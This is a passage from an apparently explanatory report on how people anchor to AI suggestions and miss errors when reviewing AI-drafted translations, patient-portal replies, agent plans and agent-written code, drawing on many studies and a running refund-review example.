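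In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again while seeing an AI system's estimates. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 when the experts had a ten-second countdown and 0.41 when they did not. The AI's estimates helped on average, with the experts' typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues cite findings that people generally move only about 30% of the way towards advice, and that general practitioners gave an AI's cancer-risk estimates a weight of about 0.54.

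The figure of 0.44 is probably too high, though. Even if the experts had ignored the AI, their second estimates would have resembled its numbers, because both depend on how many tumour cells the image contains. That resemblance would have inflated the model's estimate of the AI's influence. The experts also moved towards the AI's number when it was worse than their own, though less strongly, which is better evidence of a real pull. Showing randomly chosen experts a number 20 points higher than the AI's would have settled the question, because the added 20 points would have been unrelated to the image.

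Random assignment removes this problem, but separating bias from sensible trust also requires giving reviewers all the facts. In the original lamp refund, the order and the shop's policy together fix the amount at $40, so a reviewer who can see both can learn nothing more from the proposal. If the shop then assigns proposals of $40 and $80 at random, the two groups should settle on the same amounts, and any reliable difference is a fault in the review. For the scratched lamp, reviewers might reasonably treat the agent's figure as a hint about what the shop usually pays. Showing them what the shop paid in similar cases removes most of that reason to rely on the figure.

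Even experts can be influenced by an irrelevant number, as people were by the wheel of fortune. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals tossed two dice before deciding on a sentence, and their sentences moved towards the number they had thrown. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for professional estate agents, but part of that influence may be reasonable because a list price, unlike a dice roll, may reflect things about a house that an agent can't see.

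### Closeness to a draft

Text has no single number to compare, so researchers measure how similar the final version is to the draft. The largest such measurement, in *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper about training on old edits, uses the unseen-proposal design. It covers 24,220 English–Hindi segments that people had post-edited from an older system's drafts. The researchers had a newer model translate the same segments and calculated the edit distance from each machine version to the editor's version. The editor's version was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of segments, closer to the newer model's translation in 23.7%, and equally close to both in 21.0%. On average, it was 0.43 edits per word from the draft the editor had seen and 0.52 from the translation the editor had not seen.

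Dhaipule and colleagues reason that the two distances would be similar if the editors had worked independently of the draft, but the distances could still differ because one system's vocabulary may be nearer to what Hindi translators write. The gap of 0.09 could therefore overstate or understate the draft's pull. If the newer model is better, translators working alone would tend to write something closer to its output, and the gap would understate the pull.

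A small sample of translations written from scratch would fix this. Suppose those translations were 0.60 edits per word from the old system's output and 0.55 from the new system's. They would be closer to the new system's output by 0.05, whereas the post-edits are closer to the old system's by 0.09, so the draft's pull would be 0.14. The researchers also kept only post-edits with certain changes to style and punctuation, so segments that editors approved unchanged should be missing, and the percentages don't describe Amazon's post-editing as a whole.

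Even with a baseline, a final version may be close to the draft only because the draft was good. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, gave 15 professional post-editors the same 99 English passages to put into Czech. Each editor started from a mixture of drafts from 13 machine systems, a finished human translation and English text with no draft, without knowing which was which. On a scale where 1 means identical, the final versions had an average similarity of 0.75 to the machine drafts and 0.90 to the human translation. Among the machine systems, similarity ranged from 0.65 for the weakest to 0.80 for the best. Presumably, better drafts needed less fixing.

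Instructions also affect how much people edit. In a second round, Zouhar and colleagues told other professionals to fix only true errors and ignore their personal preferences. When this group edited one system's previously unedited drafts, the results had a similarity of 0.92 to the drafts, compared with 0.80 for the first-round post-editors. Someone who saw only the 0.92 might mistake following instructions for heavy anchoring. The instruction doesn't explain everything, however, because the second group changed the human translation slightly more than the post-editors had (a similarity of 0.87 against 0.90).

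### Comparing edited text with text written from scratch

In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) combined a from-scratch comparison with a draft swap. They hired 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages. For each of the 107 short English documents in the main task, one of the three translated from scratch, another edited a draft from Google Translate, and the third edited a draft from mBART-50, an openly available model. The translators' roles varied from document to document, and they didn't know that the drafts came from two systems.

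In all six languages, translators changed Google's drafts less than mBART-50's. They couldn't tell the systems apart, so greater trust in Google can't be the reason. They left about 25% of Google's sentences untouched in Dutch and Italian but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Differences in the drafts, or in the habits of the three translators per language, are likelier causes of this gap than anchoring that is eight times as strong in Dutch as in Ukrainian. Google's drafts also raised the median speed by between 32% (Vietnamese) and 119% (Dutch), which could reflect good drafts or hasty checking.

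*DivEMT* doesn't show how strong the pull was, because Sarti and colleagues compared each edited version only with its own draft and didn't assess the quality of the results. They also asked translators not to delete drafts systematically, so some closeness was part of the assignment. The missing comparison would be simple to make with the public data. If Google's draft pulls the final version toward it, versions edited from that draft should be closer to it than versions translated from scratch or edited from mBART-50's draft.

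Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared from-scratch translations with edited machine translations and found that edited text keeps traces of the machine's output. He measured lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, in three collections of translations. Raw machine text was the least varied in every comparison, from-scratch text was the most varied, and edited text was in between. The order of word types, such as nouns and verbs, showed nearly the same pattern, with edited text usually between the other two.

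We can calculate from his figures how much of the machine's deficit the editors left in place. This is the weight-of-advice measure applied to whole texts.

| Translation | Machine text's shortfall in variety | Edited text's shortfall | Share left after editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German to English, news | 2.9% | 2.1% | 70% |
| English to German, news | 3.6% | 1.8% | 50% |
| Spanish to German, news | 5.9% | 1.3% | 21% |
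| English to German, subtitles | 10.9% | 3.9% | 35% |
| English to French, subtitles | 6.0% | 1.2% | 19% |

These shares are rough, and each collection has a flaw. The editors of the news texts were told to make only minimal changes, and the from-scratch versions were translated from Czech, not from the language the machine had translated. For the subtitles, professionals did the editing, but volunteers may have written the from-scratch versions. The fairest comparison is a set of 1,000 sentences of Chinese news, where professionals did both jobs and edited fully. There the edited English was 4.8% less varied than the from-scratch English (about 0.133 compared with 0.14), so the trace seems real, but it is small. This set isn't in the table because its raw machine text came from a different system than the drafts.

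Pull toward the machine draft doesn't fully explain one of Toral's measures, the share of content words such as nouns and verbs. This share was lower in edited text than in from-scratch text, but in several comparisons it was also lower than in the raw machine text. In the English–German news, it was 0.7% below the from-scratch level in the raw machine text and 2.5% below after editing. Pull alone would have left the edited text between the other two, so something else about editing must have contributed.

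How far a draft's quality carries over into the final version depends on what the editor knows. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had a group of translators and linguists and a group of language technology specialists edit French drafts of English research abstracts in that field. The drafts came from three systems, and the editors weren't told which. When the draft was poor, the translators' final versions were poor too, but the specialists' were not. The translators made about 7 to 11 edits per 100 words, depending on the system, and the specialists made 14 to 24.

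Minder and colleagues offer two explanations. Translators learn to make only necessary changes when they post-edit, or they may have lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. The specialists also knew what the text was supposed to say, since the researchers encouraged them to work on their own papers. The result is tentative because there were only four translators and the quality scores cover just 24 texts, but it suggests that a shop should measure the index separately for reviewers who know the products and those who don't.

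### The same mistake from many people

A shared draft can also make people's errors more alike. In *The impact of machine translation on the translation quality* (Zhang and Qian, 2023), ten second-year students translated one English text of about 300 words into Chinese from scratch and post-edited a machine translation of another. In the from-scratch text, the students who mistranslated "native English speaker" made different errors. One wrote the equivalent of "people who use English as the main language", and another added that English might not be the only language in the speaker's country. In the post-edited text, seven of the ten rendered "English speakers with no other language" as "English users", and seven kept the same awkward phrase about grammar.

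The students made an average of 17.9 accuracy errors when post-editing and 14.4 when translating from scratch. Their total errors rose from 22.3 to 24.8, a difference that could be due to chance. All the students translated the same text from scratch and post-edited the same second text. Zhang and Qian matched the two for difficulty, but the second may still have contained harder phrases, which could explain the extra errors. A draft swap on one text would rule this out. The identical wording is stronger evidence than the error counts, since seven people are unlikely to arrive independently at the same wrong phrase.

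A second reviewer helps less when the proposal leads both reviewers to make the same mistakes. If two people each overlook 30% of errors for unrelated reasons, both will overlook only 9%, but if the proposal causes them to overlook the same errors, that figure could be as high as 30%. This is another reason to treat the two-reviewer estimate of missed errors as a minimum.

But identical choices don't always mean anchoring. Litwin (2025), in *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, examined 94 students' Polish translations of a sentence from a tourist website about Rhodes. The English sentence, a clumsy translation from Greek, said that "one can determine the ruins" of a church. In 66 of the 94 versions, the ruins remained something a visitor sees instead of becoming the subject of the sentence, and 66 versions kept the original sentence order. Litwin counts both as anchoring effects.

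But the supposed anchor here was the text the students had to translate, and translators normally keep much of the original's structure. Without a group working from a differently worded source, there is no way to tell how much of the 70% is excessive. His further tests, which compared the ratio of characters to words in the two groups of translations, were also not statistically significant. Keeping the structure may not be a steady trait of certain students, since a steady trait would have led more of them to keep both features than chance would predict, and 45 did so when chance alone would give about 46.

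### Wording, meaning, amounts and recipients

Much of the pull in these studies affects wording, where it often does no harm. *DivEMT* includes the English sentence "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." The Dutch translator who edited mBART-50's draft replaced only one verb, while the one who worked from scratch used a different term for the waterways and a simpler ending. A Dutch reader would get the same information from both. Toral worries that less varied text could impoverish a language over time, but he also notes that technical translation needs consistency. A shop may also prefer its refund messages to sound alike.

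The Arabic draft of the same sentence mistranslated "waterways" as "railways". The translator corrected the error, which would otherwise have misled readers. Similarity scores, like edit distance, don't measure how much a word matters, so a shop can't use them to judge whether it is dangerous for its reviewers to stay so close to the draft.

When a proposal is a number, the harm depends on whether it moves the final number across a threshold that changes the decision. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for one kind of genetic test. Of 560 estimates that experts made with the AI's help, 67 crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. Although the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, 38 of these crossings changed a right decision to a wrong one, and only 29 did the reverse. A shop where refunds above $50 need a manager's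 approval should likewise count how often a proposal moves the final amount across $50.

Recipients need a different calculation because the numerical difference between two account numbers is meaningless. Suppose a customer has an old card and a new one on file, and the order shows that they paid with the new one. The shop runs a draft swap with both cards. When the agent proposes the new card, 1% of reviewers switch to the old one. When it proposes the old card, 12% leave it in place. The pull is the difference between these two rates, 11 percentage points. It should be zero, since reviewers can tell from the order which card is right.

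## Errors that survive when people edit drafts

Staying close to a draft can do harm only where the draft is wrong. To study this, researchers have an expert mark the errors in a draft, then count how many remain after someone edits it. Most of these counts come from translation. Fewer come from medicine, but the medical cases are more like an agent's actions, because a patient may follow wrong advice in a reply before anyone can correct it.

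### Reading the source is not the same as checking against it

In *Source or Target First?*, Volkart, Girletti and colleagues gave 20 master's students in Geneva an English news article of about 540 words, which the translation service DeepL had translated into French and Italian in February 2020. Professors of translation had marked 52 errors in the French draft and 42 in the Italian one. The students had to make the text good enough to publish, and on average they corrected half of the marked errors.

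Volkart and colleagues also tested whether it helps to read the source text first. For half of the article, the screen showed the English segment and students had to click to see the draft. For the other half, it showed the draft and they had to click to see the English. When the draft came first, students took an average of 58 seconds per segment to open the English, and most had begun editing or looking things up by then. Some edited the whole segment before looking at the English. When the English came first, they spent about 4 seconds on it, roughly the time it takes to read.

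Students corrected almost the same share of errors whether they saw the English first (50.5%) or the draft first (50.0%). Most had evidently read the English when it came first, so reading it was not enough. An editor has to compare the two sentences to catch a wrong meaning. Similarly, reviewers will probably read a customer's order if the review screen opens with it, but that doesn't make them likely to compare the refund with it. Highlighting suspect words may help more. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators edited 16% to 20% more of the planted critical errors with highlights than without.

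The one-half figure comes from students with little practice in post-editing, and a single professor per language decided what counted as an error. If some of the marked errors were matters of taste, the students did better than the figure suggests.

### Why fluent errors are harder to catch

Older translation systems often made errors that anyone could see in the translated text, such as a word left in English or a sentence with broken grammar. Neural systems, which Google introduced in 2016, produce much more fluent text, so a draft can have the wrong meaning and still read well.

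In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada compares how students corrected translations from Google's older system and its neural system. In 2014, he asked 43 Japanese students to correct the older system's translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. In 2017, he gave 28 students with similar English the neural system's translation of the same passage.

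| | Older system | Neural system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Surviving, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share corrected | 78% | 68% |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural draft, but it still produced a better final text, with fewer than half as many surviving errors. Neither group reached the 85% correction rate that Yamada takes as the professional standard. That figure comes from Comparin and Mendes's 2017 study of post-editing in a business, where a relatively high number of errors of meaning still survived.

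Yamada's explanation is that the neural system makes the same kinds of error as the students. When the students translated from scratch, 42% of their errors were mistranslations, and mistranslation was also the neural system's most common error. A student who would misread the English the same way is unlikely to notice the machine's mistake.

In one sentence of the passage, Apple's chief executive, Gil Amelio, "turned to NeXT Computer" after the company failed to deliver a new operating system. In the Japanese draft, he moved to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. This sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors that survived, yet the students changed it less than the average sentence, so most of them probably never noticed the problem. They did notice a problem in the sentence that credits Jobs as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, which the draft translated as becoming a member. They edited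 this sentence more than average, but some of them wrote that he had invested money, which is also wrong, though an edit log would count it as a correction.

However, fluency may not fully explain the lower share. These two sentences also caused the most trouble in 2014, when the draft came from the older system. The neural system may have removed the errors that students would have corrected anyway and left the hard ones. The drop could also be due to chance, since the neural draft had only 10 major errors and Yamada's conclusion reports no significant difference between the correction rates.

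If improved agents stop making easily spotted errors first, an organization that upgrades its agent should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if they work as carefully as before. That share would fall further because people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

### Many edits, few major errors removed

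More recent studies have used better drafts and professional editors. In the Czech experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, 17 other professionals revised the post-edited texts and rated each remaining error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical). They also received the best system's unedited draft, without knowing which text it was. Its errors averaged 0.83 points per sentence, compared with 0.28 for the same system's texts after post-editing. Measured by this score, the first editors had removed about two thirds of the error.

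Across all the systems, Zouhar and colleagues found no significant link between the quality of the draft and the severity of the errors left after post-editing. The type of text seemed to matter more, with average severity ranging from 0.26 points for a lease to 0.74 for news. Texts that the first group had translated from scratch scored 0.61, above the overall average of 0.51, so working from a machine draft did not leave more errors than translating from scratch. But these figures leave out any errors that the revisers also missed.

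In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) had expert raters mark errors in translations before and after editing. The researchers, who work at Google, wanted good ways to collect translations for developing and testing translation systems, where a surviving error can be passed on to the next model. For 460 English passages translated into German, the best drafts came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and others came from a conventional system of middling quality.

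| | GPT-4's drafts | Middling system's drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages that human editors changed | 68% | 87% |
| Major errors before editing | 211 | 470 |
| Change in major errors after editing | −4.3% | −41.3% |

The editors changed two thirds of GPT-4's passages, but the number of major errors hardly fell. The share of passages without any error rose by 12 percentage points, so the editing did help, but it seems to have fixed mostly minor errors. In GPT-4's drafts, about half of the minor errors were fluency errors, which an editor can spot by reading only the German, while about half of the major errors were accuracy errors. Starting from a better draft still led to a better result, with about 200 major errors left after editing GPT-4's drafts, compared with about 275 for the middling system.

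The 4.3% is the net change in major errors, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that editors caught. The total would fall by about the same amount if editors corrected 50 major errors and introduced 41 new ones, and Liu and colleagues found that some passages did get worse. Raters may also judge the same error differently from one version to the next, which could easily shift a total of 211 by a few errors.

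Liu and colleagues also had people edit translations by other people. The editors changed only 35% of these passages, even though raters had found more major errors in them (263) than in GPT-4's drafts. The number of major errors fell by 2.7%. A language model that edited the same human translations reduced major errors by 27.8%, but it increased them by 8.5% when it edited GPT-4's drafts. Like Yamada, Liu and colleagues suggest that people overlook errors that follow familiar patterns. Both models are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. If this explanation is right, though, people will find errors harder to spot as machines' writing becomes more like their own.

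### What becomes of each error

Minder and colleagues looked at each error separately in 24 machine-translated research abstracts that both translators and language technology specialists had edited. A change in the total number of errors can't show whether editors overlooked an error or tried and failed to correct it.

| | Translators | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error corrected | 194 (54%) | 255 (72%) |
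| Error changed but still wrong | 33 (9%) | 30 (8%) |
| Error left alone | 131 (37%) | 68 (19%) |
| Correct text changed, still correct | 49 | 99 |
| Correct text made wrong | 26 | 33 |

The percentages are shares of the errors in the drafts. Translators and specialists failed at about the same rate when they tried to correct something, but translators left almost twice the share of errors untouched. Many of the errors were wrong technical terms, which can look like good French to anyone who doesn't know the field. Specialists who edited their own abstracts, as the researchers had encouraged them to do, had a further advantage.

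Even so, distorted meanings and wrong terms were among the five most common types of error in both groups' final versions. An experienced refund reviewer is in a similar position to these specialists. They may know at once that the shop never refunds delivery charges, but they need to open the order to see how many lamps broke.

### How common needless edits are

By the same counts, 132 of the specialists' 417 edits (32%) and 75 of the translators' 302 (25%) changed something that was already right. These shares are close to the 34% in the small study of Finnish students mentioned earlier. Most of these changes did no harm, but some introduced errors, which made up a quarter of all the errors in the specialists' final versions and 14% of those in the translators'. The specialists caught more errors but also made more needless edits, perhaps because people who are comfortable with a subject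 make more changes of every kind.

The students in Volkart and colleagues' study made between four and five changes per 100 words to text that the professors had not marked as wrong. That is about 25 changes over the whole article, roughly as many as the errors each student corrected. Some of these changes may have improved the text, but between a quarter and a half of all edits in these studies did not repair a marked error.

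Students also made more of these optional changes when they saw the English first (5.1 per 100 words, compared with 4.3), but they didn't correct more errors. So if a shop redesigned its review screen and the edit rate went up, the extra edits could all be unnecessary.

### Doctors and faulty replies

Patients in many health systems can write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals now have a language model draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors correct such drafts, in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, these were:

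- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarizes an experiment in which 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited.

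These figures imply that for every error, at least four doctors edited the reply but left the error in, as the reviewer in the lamp refund did.

The stomach-bug reply would have been reasonable for a child with a stomach virus. It was wrong only because of the symptoms in the parent's message, and just five doctors caught it. The blood-clot reply was similar because its error was an omission. Yet most doctors also missed the misspelled medicine, which they could have spotted from the draft alone. So a lack of visible signs in the draft can't be the only reason errors survive. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

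Every doctor worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors the drafts caused. A doctor who doesn't know the current vaccination advice would also get it wrong when writing from scratch. The simulation may also have made the doctors less careful than they would be with real patients. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error, probably far more than in everyday use, and people tend to catch more errors when errors are common. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 100 made-up cancer patients' messages in which about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

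The doctors noticed little wrong with the drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Surveys of reviewers' confidence therefore can't replace measuring what they catch.

### In live use, clinicians discard most drafts

Records from hospitals that use such drafts look quite different. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts, and the share in one pilot rose to 35.8% after nurses joined. In that pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, found a similar rate of use, 19.4%. A more recent review by Guo, Hu and colleagues, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026),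 also found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and almost always had to edit them.

How often clinicians use AI drafts depends on whether use means starting from the draft or keeping its wording. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks. The clinicians could begin each reply from the draft or from a blank page, and they began 58% of their 919 replies from the draft. But only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, ended up with more than a tenth of their wording matching the draft. Departments also varied widely. Neurologists began 95% of their replies from the draft, and oncologists 21%.

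One of the replies shows what a clinician can add to a draft. A patient recovering from norovirus had asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, by which time the virus should have gone. The clinician saw that the sample was for a calprotectin test, which detects inflammation in the gut, and advised waiting four weeks.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the amount of editing as a sign that clinicians use the drafts safely. But they measured wording and time, not whether the drafts or the final replies were medically correct, and heavy editing doesn't show that they were. In another pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors made substantive edits but kept the drafts' pleasantries. This shows that they cared about the content, but it doesn't show whether they got it right.

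### How much editing is only a difference between doctors

Clinicians might change most of a draft even if nothing were wrong with it. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much, using messages from patients of a rural US health system. They did not observe anyone editing. Instead, they compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, and had another model match up the content. If M is the amount of matching content, A what the clinician would have to add to the draft and D what they would have to delete, the score is

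2M / (2M + A + D)

A score of 1 means the clinician would change nothing. If the clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has six, and two sentences appear in both, then M is 2, A is 2 and D is 4, and the score is 0.4.

The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, and clinicians' replies scored 0.24 when the researchers used them as drafts for other clinicians. So a clinician would rewrite a competent colleague's reply about as heavily as a draft from the best models. Much of the editing in live use may reflect different judgements and habits, and a hospital can't treat the amount of editing as a count of corrected errors.

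Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.26 as 26% less editing, but that doesn't mean 26% less work than writing the reply from scratch. In the example, the clinician could either write four sentences on a blank page or read the draft, delete four sentences and write two. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's article about the study, warns that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply. The Dutch clinicians took about the same time either way, with a median of 153 seconds when they kept a good part of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page.

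The comparison also shows that drafts tend to leave out questions to the patient. Without special instructions, the smaller models asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, and clinicians in 34% of replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. An editor has to think of such a question without a wrong word in the draft to prompt it, and with a plausible answer already in front of them.

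### Why the experiment and the live records differ

In the experiment, between 35% and 45% of doctors sent a given faulty draft unedited. In the live pilot with the lowest figure, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. These figures are compatible because doctors in the experiment had to deal with every draft they were given, while clinicians in live use choose which drafts to work with. They may choose drafts that answer simple questions or sound like their own writing. Some drafts also go unused for reasons unrelated to quality. In the New York study, for example, the system wrote drafts even for the 80% of messages that never received a reply.

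This choice can protect patients while making the reviewers look worse. Suppose there are 100 faulty drafts and clinicians spot the error in 33 of them, as in the experiment. They discard 30 of those and write their own replies, and correct the other 3. They miss the error in the remaining 67, but discard 47 of these anyway because of tone or length, and send 20. If the clinicians' own replies are right, 20 faulty replies reach patients instead of 67. But anyone who looks only at the drafts clinicians used will find 23 faulty ones, 3 of them corrected, which is a catch rate of 13%.

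To measure how often its clinicians catch errors in drafts, a hospital therefore has to include the drafts they discarded and find out why they discarded them. It also has to check the replies they wrote from scratch, because a doctor who discards a draft that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug may do so because of its tone and still miss the ketoacidosis.

The shop's refund queue is more like the experiment. Reviewers must decide on every proposed refund, and they can approve one with a single click. The low share of unedited drafts in hospitals therefore doesn't suggest that reviewers will approve few wrong refunds unchanged.

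## Errors that survive when people review agents' plans and actions

A doctor who edits a drafted reply sees all of it before the patient does, but people may review an agent's work in stages. The agent may show a plan before it starts, ask permission for single actions along the way, and hand over a result at the end. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review what it has done. Other researchers have measured how many errors people catch in plans, finished work and single actions, though the agents and kinds of error differed greatly between studies.

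### Editing a plan before the agent starts

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action.

In their experiment, He and colleagues independently varied whether people could edit the agent's plan or had to accept it, and whether they could intervene during execution or had to accept whatever the agent did. Editing meant adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. Intervening meant approving each action, giving the agent feedback or filling in the action themselves. Each of the four combinations had about 60 people, which let the researchers separate the effect of editing the plan from the effect of intervening later.

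Three of the plans were correct and three had a flaw. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 means the plan covers the whole request and gives the agent every detail it needs. Where the table shows two grades after editing, one is for plans edited by people who could also intervene later, and the other is for plans edited by people who couldn't.

| Task | Flaw in the agent's plan | Grade before editing | Average grade after editing |
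| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step, so the agent makes only one | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | No step for looking up the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Television repair | A needless last step, which can lead the agent to book twice | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Alarm clock | None | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.7 |

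Editing made all three correct plans worse. Some loss was likely because a plan with a grade of 5 can only go down, but the same is true whenever a reviewer edits something that is already right. For the alarm clock, editing also made the result worse. The agent set the alarms correctly in 95% and 89% of cases when people had to accept the plan, and in 75% and 82% when they could edit it. The true damage may be slightly larger, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

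The flawed plans hardly improved, although 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. In the currency task, they only had to split one step in two, but just 10% and 13% of them ended up with both transactions made. Nobody who had to accept that plan got both, even if they could intervene during execution, because the interface didn't let them add an action missing from the plan.

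People mostly didn't suspect anything was wrong. Of those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% said they trusted a flawed plan to produce the correct outcome. He and colleagues think the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Better editing tools may not stop errors from surviving review. In a user study reported in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), such tools made revising a plan feel easier but did not improve the final plans. The researchers conclude that the hard part is checking whether a change fits the rest of the plan.

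### What intervening during execution added

In the trip to Japan, the agent had a correct plan but then chose the wrong itinerary from those it had found. When people had to accept its choice, 6% and 3% of the trips were correct, compared with 23% and 22% when they could intervene. This was the only task in which intervening reliably improved the result, and more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong. To spot the mistake, a person had to compare the itinerary with a request that contained 11 details, including a visit to the deer park in Nara on 4 October.

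Across all six tasks, accuracy was 54% when the agent worked alone, 56% when people took part in both planning and execution, and 47% when people edited only the plan. These differences could be due to chance. People who took part in both stages also reported a higher mental load.

In 717 cases that He and colleagues also examined, the agent started from a plan with the top grade, yet it still produced a wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. Usually it had filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A person who approves a good plan therefore can't assume that the agent will carry it out correctly.

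The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and a current agent would make far fewer of these mistakes. The error rates are out of date, but people may still respond to plausible plans in the same way. The rule that each step becomes one action was also specific to this experiment. People had only just learned it from a tutorial, which is probably why some of them missed the flaw in the currency plan. That doesn't explain the trip to Japan, where they only needed to read the request.

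### Reviewing finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent's finished work. Each of 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming had a coding agent write six short programs. Two of the programs were correct, two had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

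One program that added up a member's charges silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a sensible test of a cancelled charge would miss it because the program handled cancellations correctly.

Dissanayake and colleagues followed all 71 usable cases of a silent defect through the stages a reviewer has to complete.

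| Stage | Cases that got this far |
| --- | --- |
| The program had a silent defect | 71 |
| The person did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check addressed a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person repaired it | 26 |

People repaired two more defects without going through these stages, bringing the total repaired to 28 of 71, or 39%. For 29 of the 43 defects that survived, people never ran a relevant check. They relied on the required tests, reran the example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. For another five, people had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

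This limits what an edit log can show. Recording whether a reviewer opened the order helps find people who never look, but it captures only the step from 71 to 65, and most of the losses came later. To learn whether the reviewer made the right comparison, the shop could, for instance, ask them to enter the number of broken items.

### Confidence, time and the type of defect

After 34 of the 43 misses, people rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had repaired the defect. Most of the doctors who edited faulty replies to patients likewise thought the drafts were safe.

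People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when each person's ratings were compared with one another. The sixteen people who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the program they repaired. This difference may partly reflect the discovery itself, since finding a defect gives people good reason to feel thorough.

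People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs whose defect they found and 5.8 minutes on those whose defect they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect and testing the repair, so forcing reviewers to spend 11 minutes wouldn't necessarily raise the catch rate. People also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they repaired the defect (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements did so only unreliably.

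The catch rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people (75%) repaired the program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 (8%) repaired a program that should have merged only overlapping classes in a gym's timetable but also merged back-to-back ones. That program used a "less than or equal to" sign where "less than" belonged. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends on which six defects the researchers chose.

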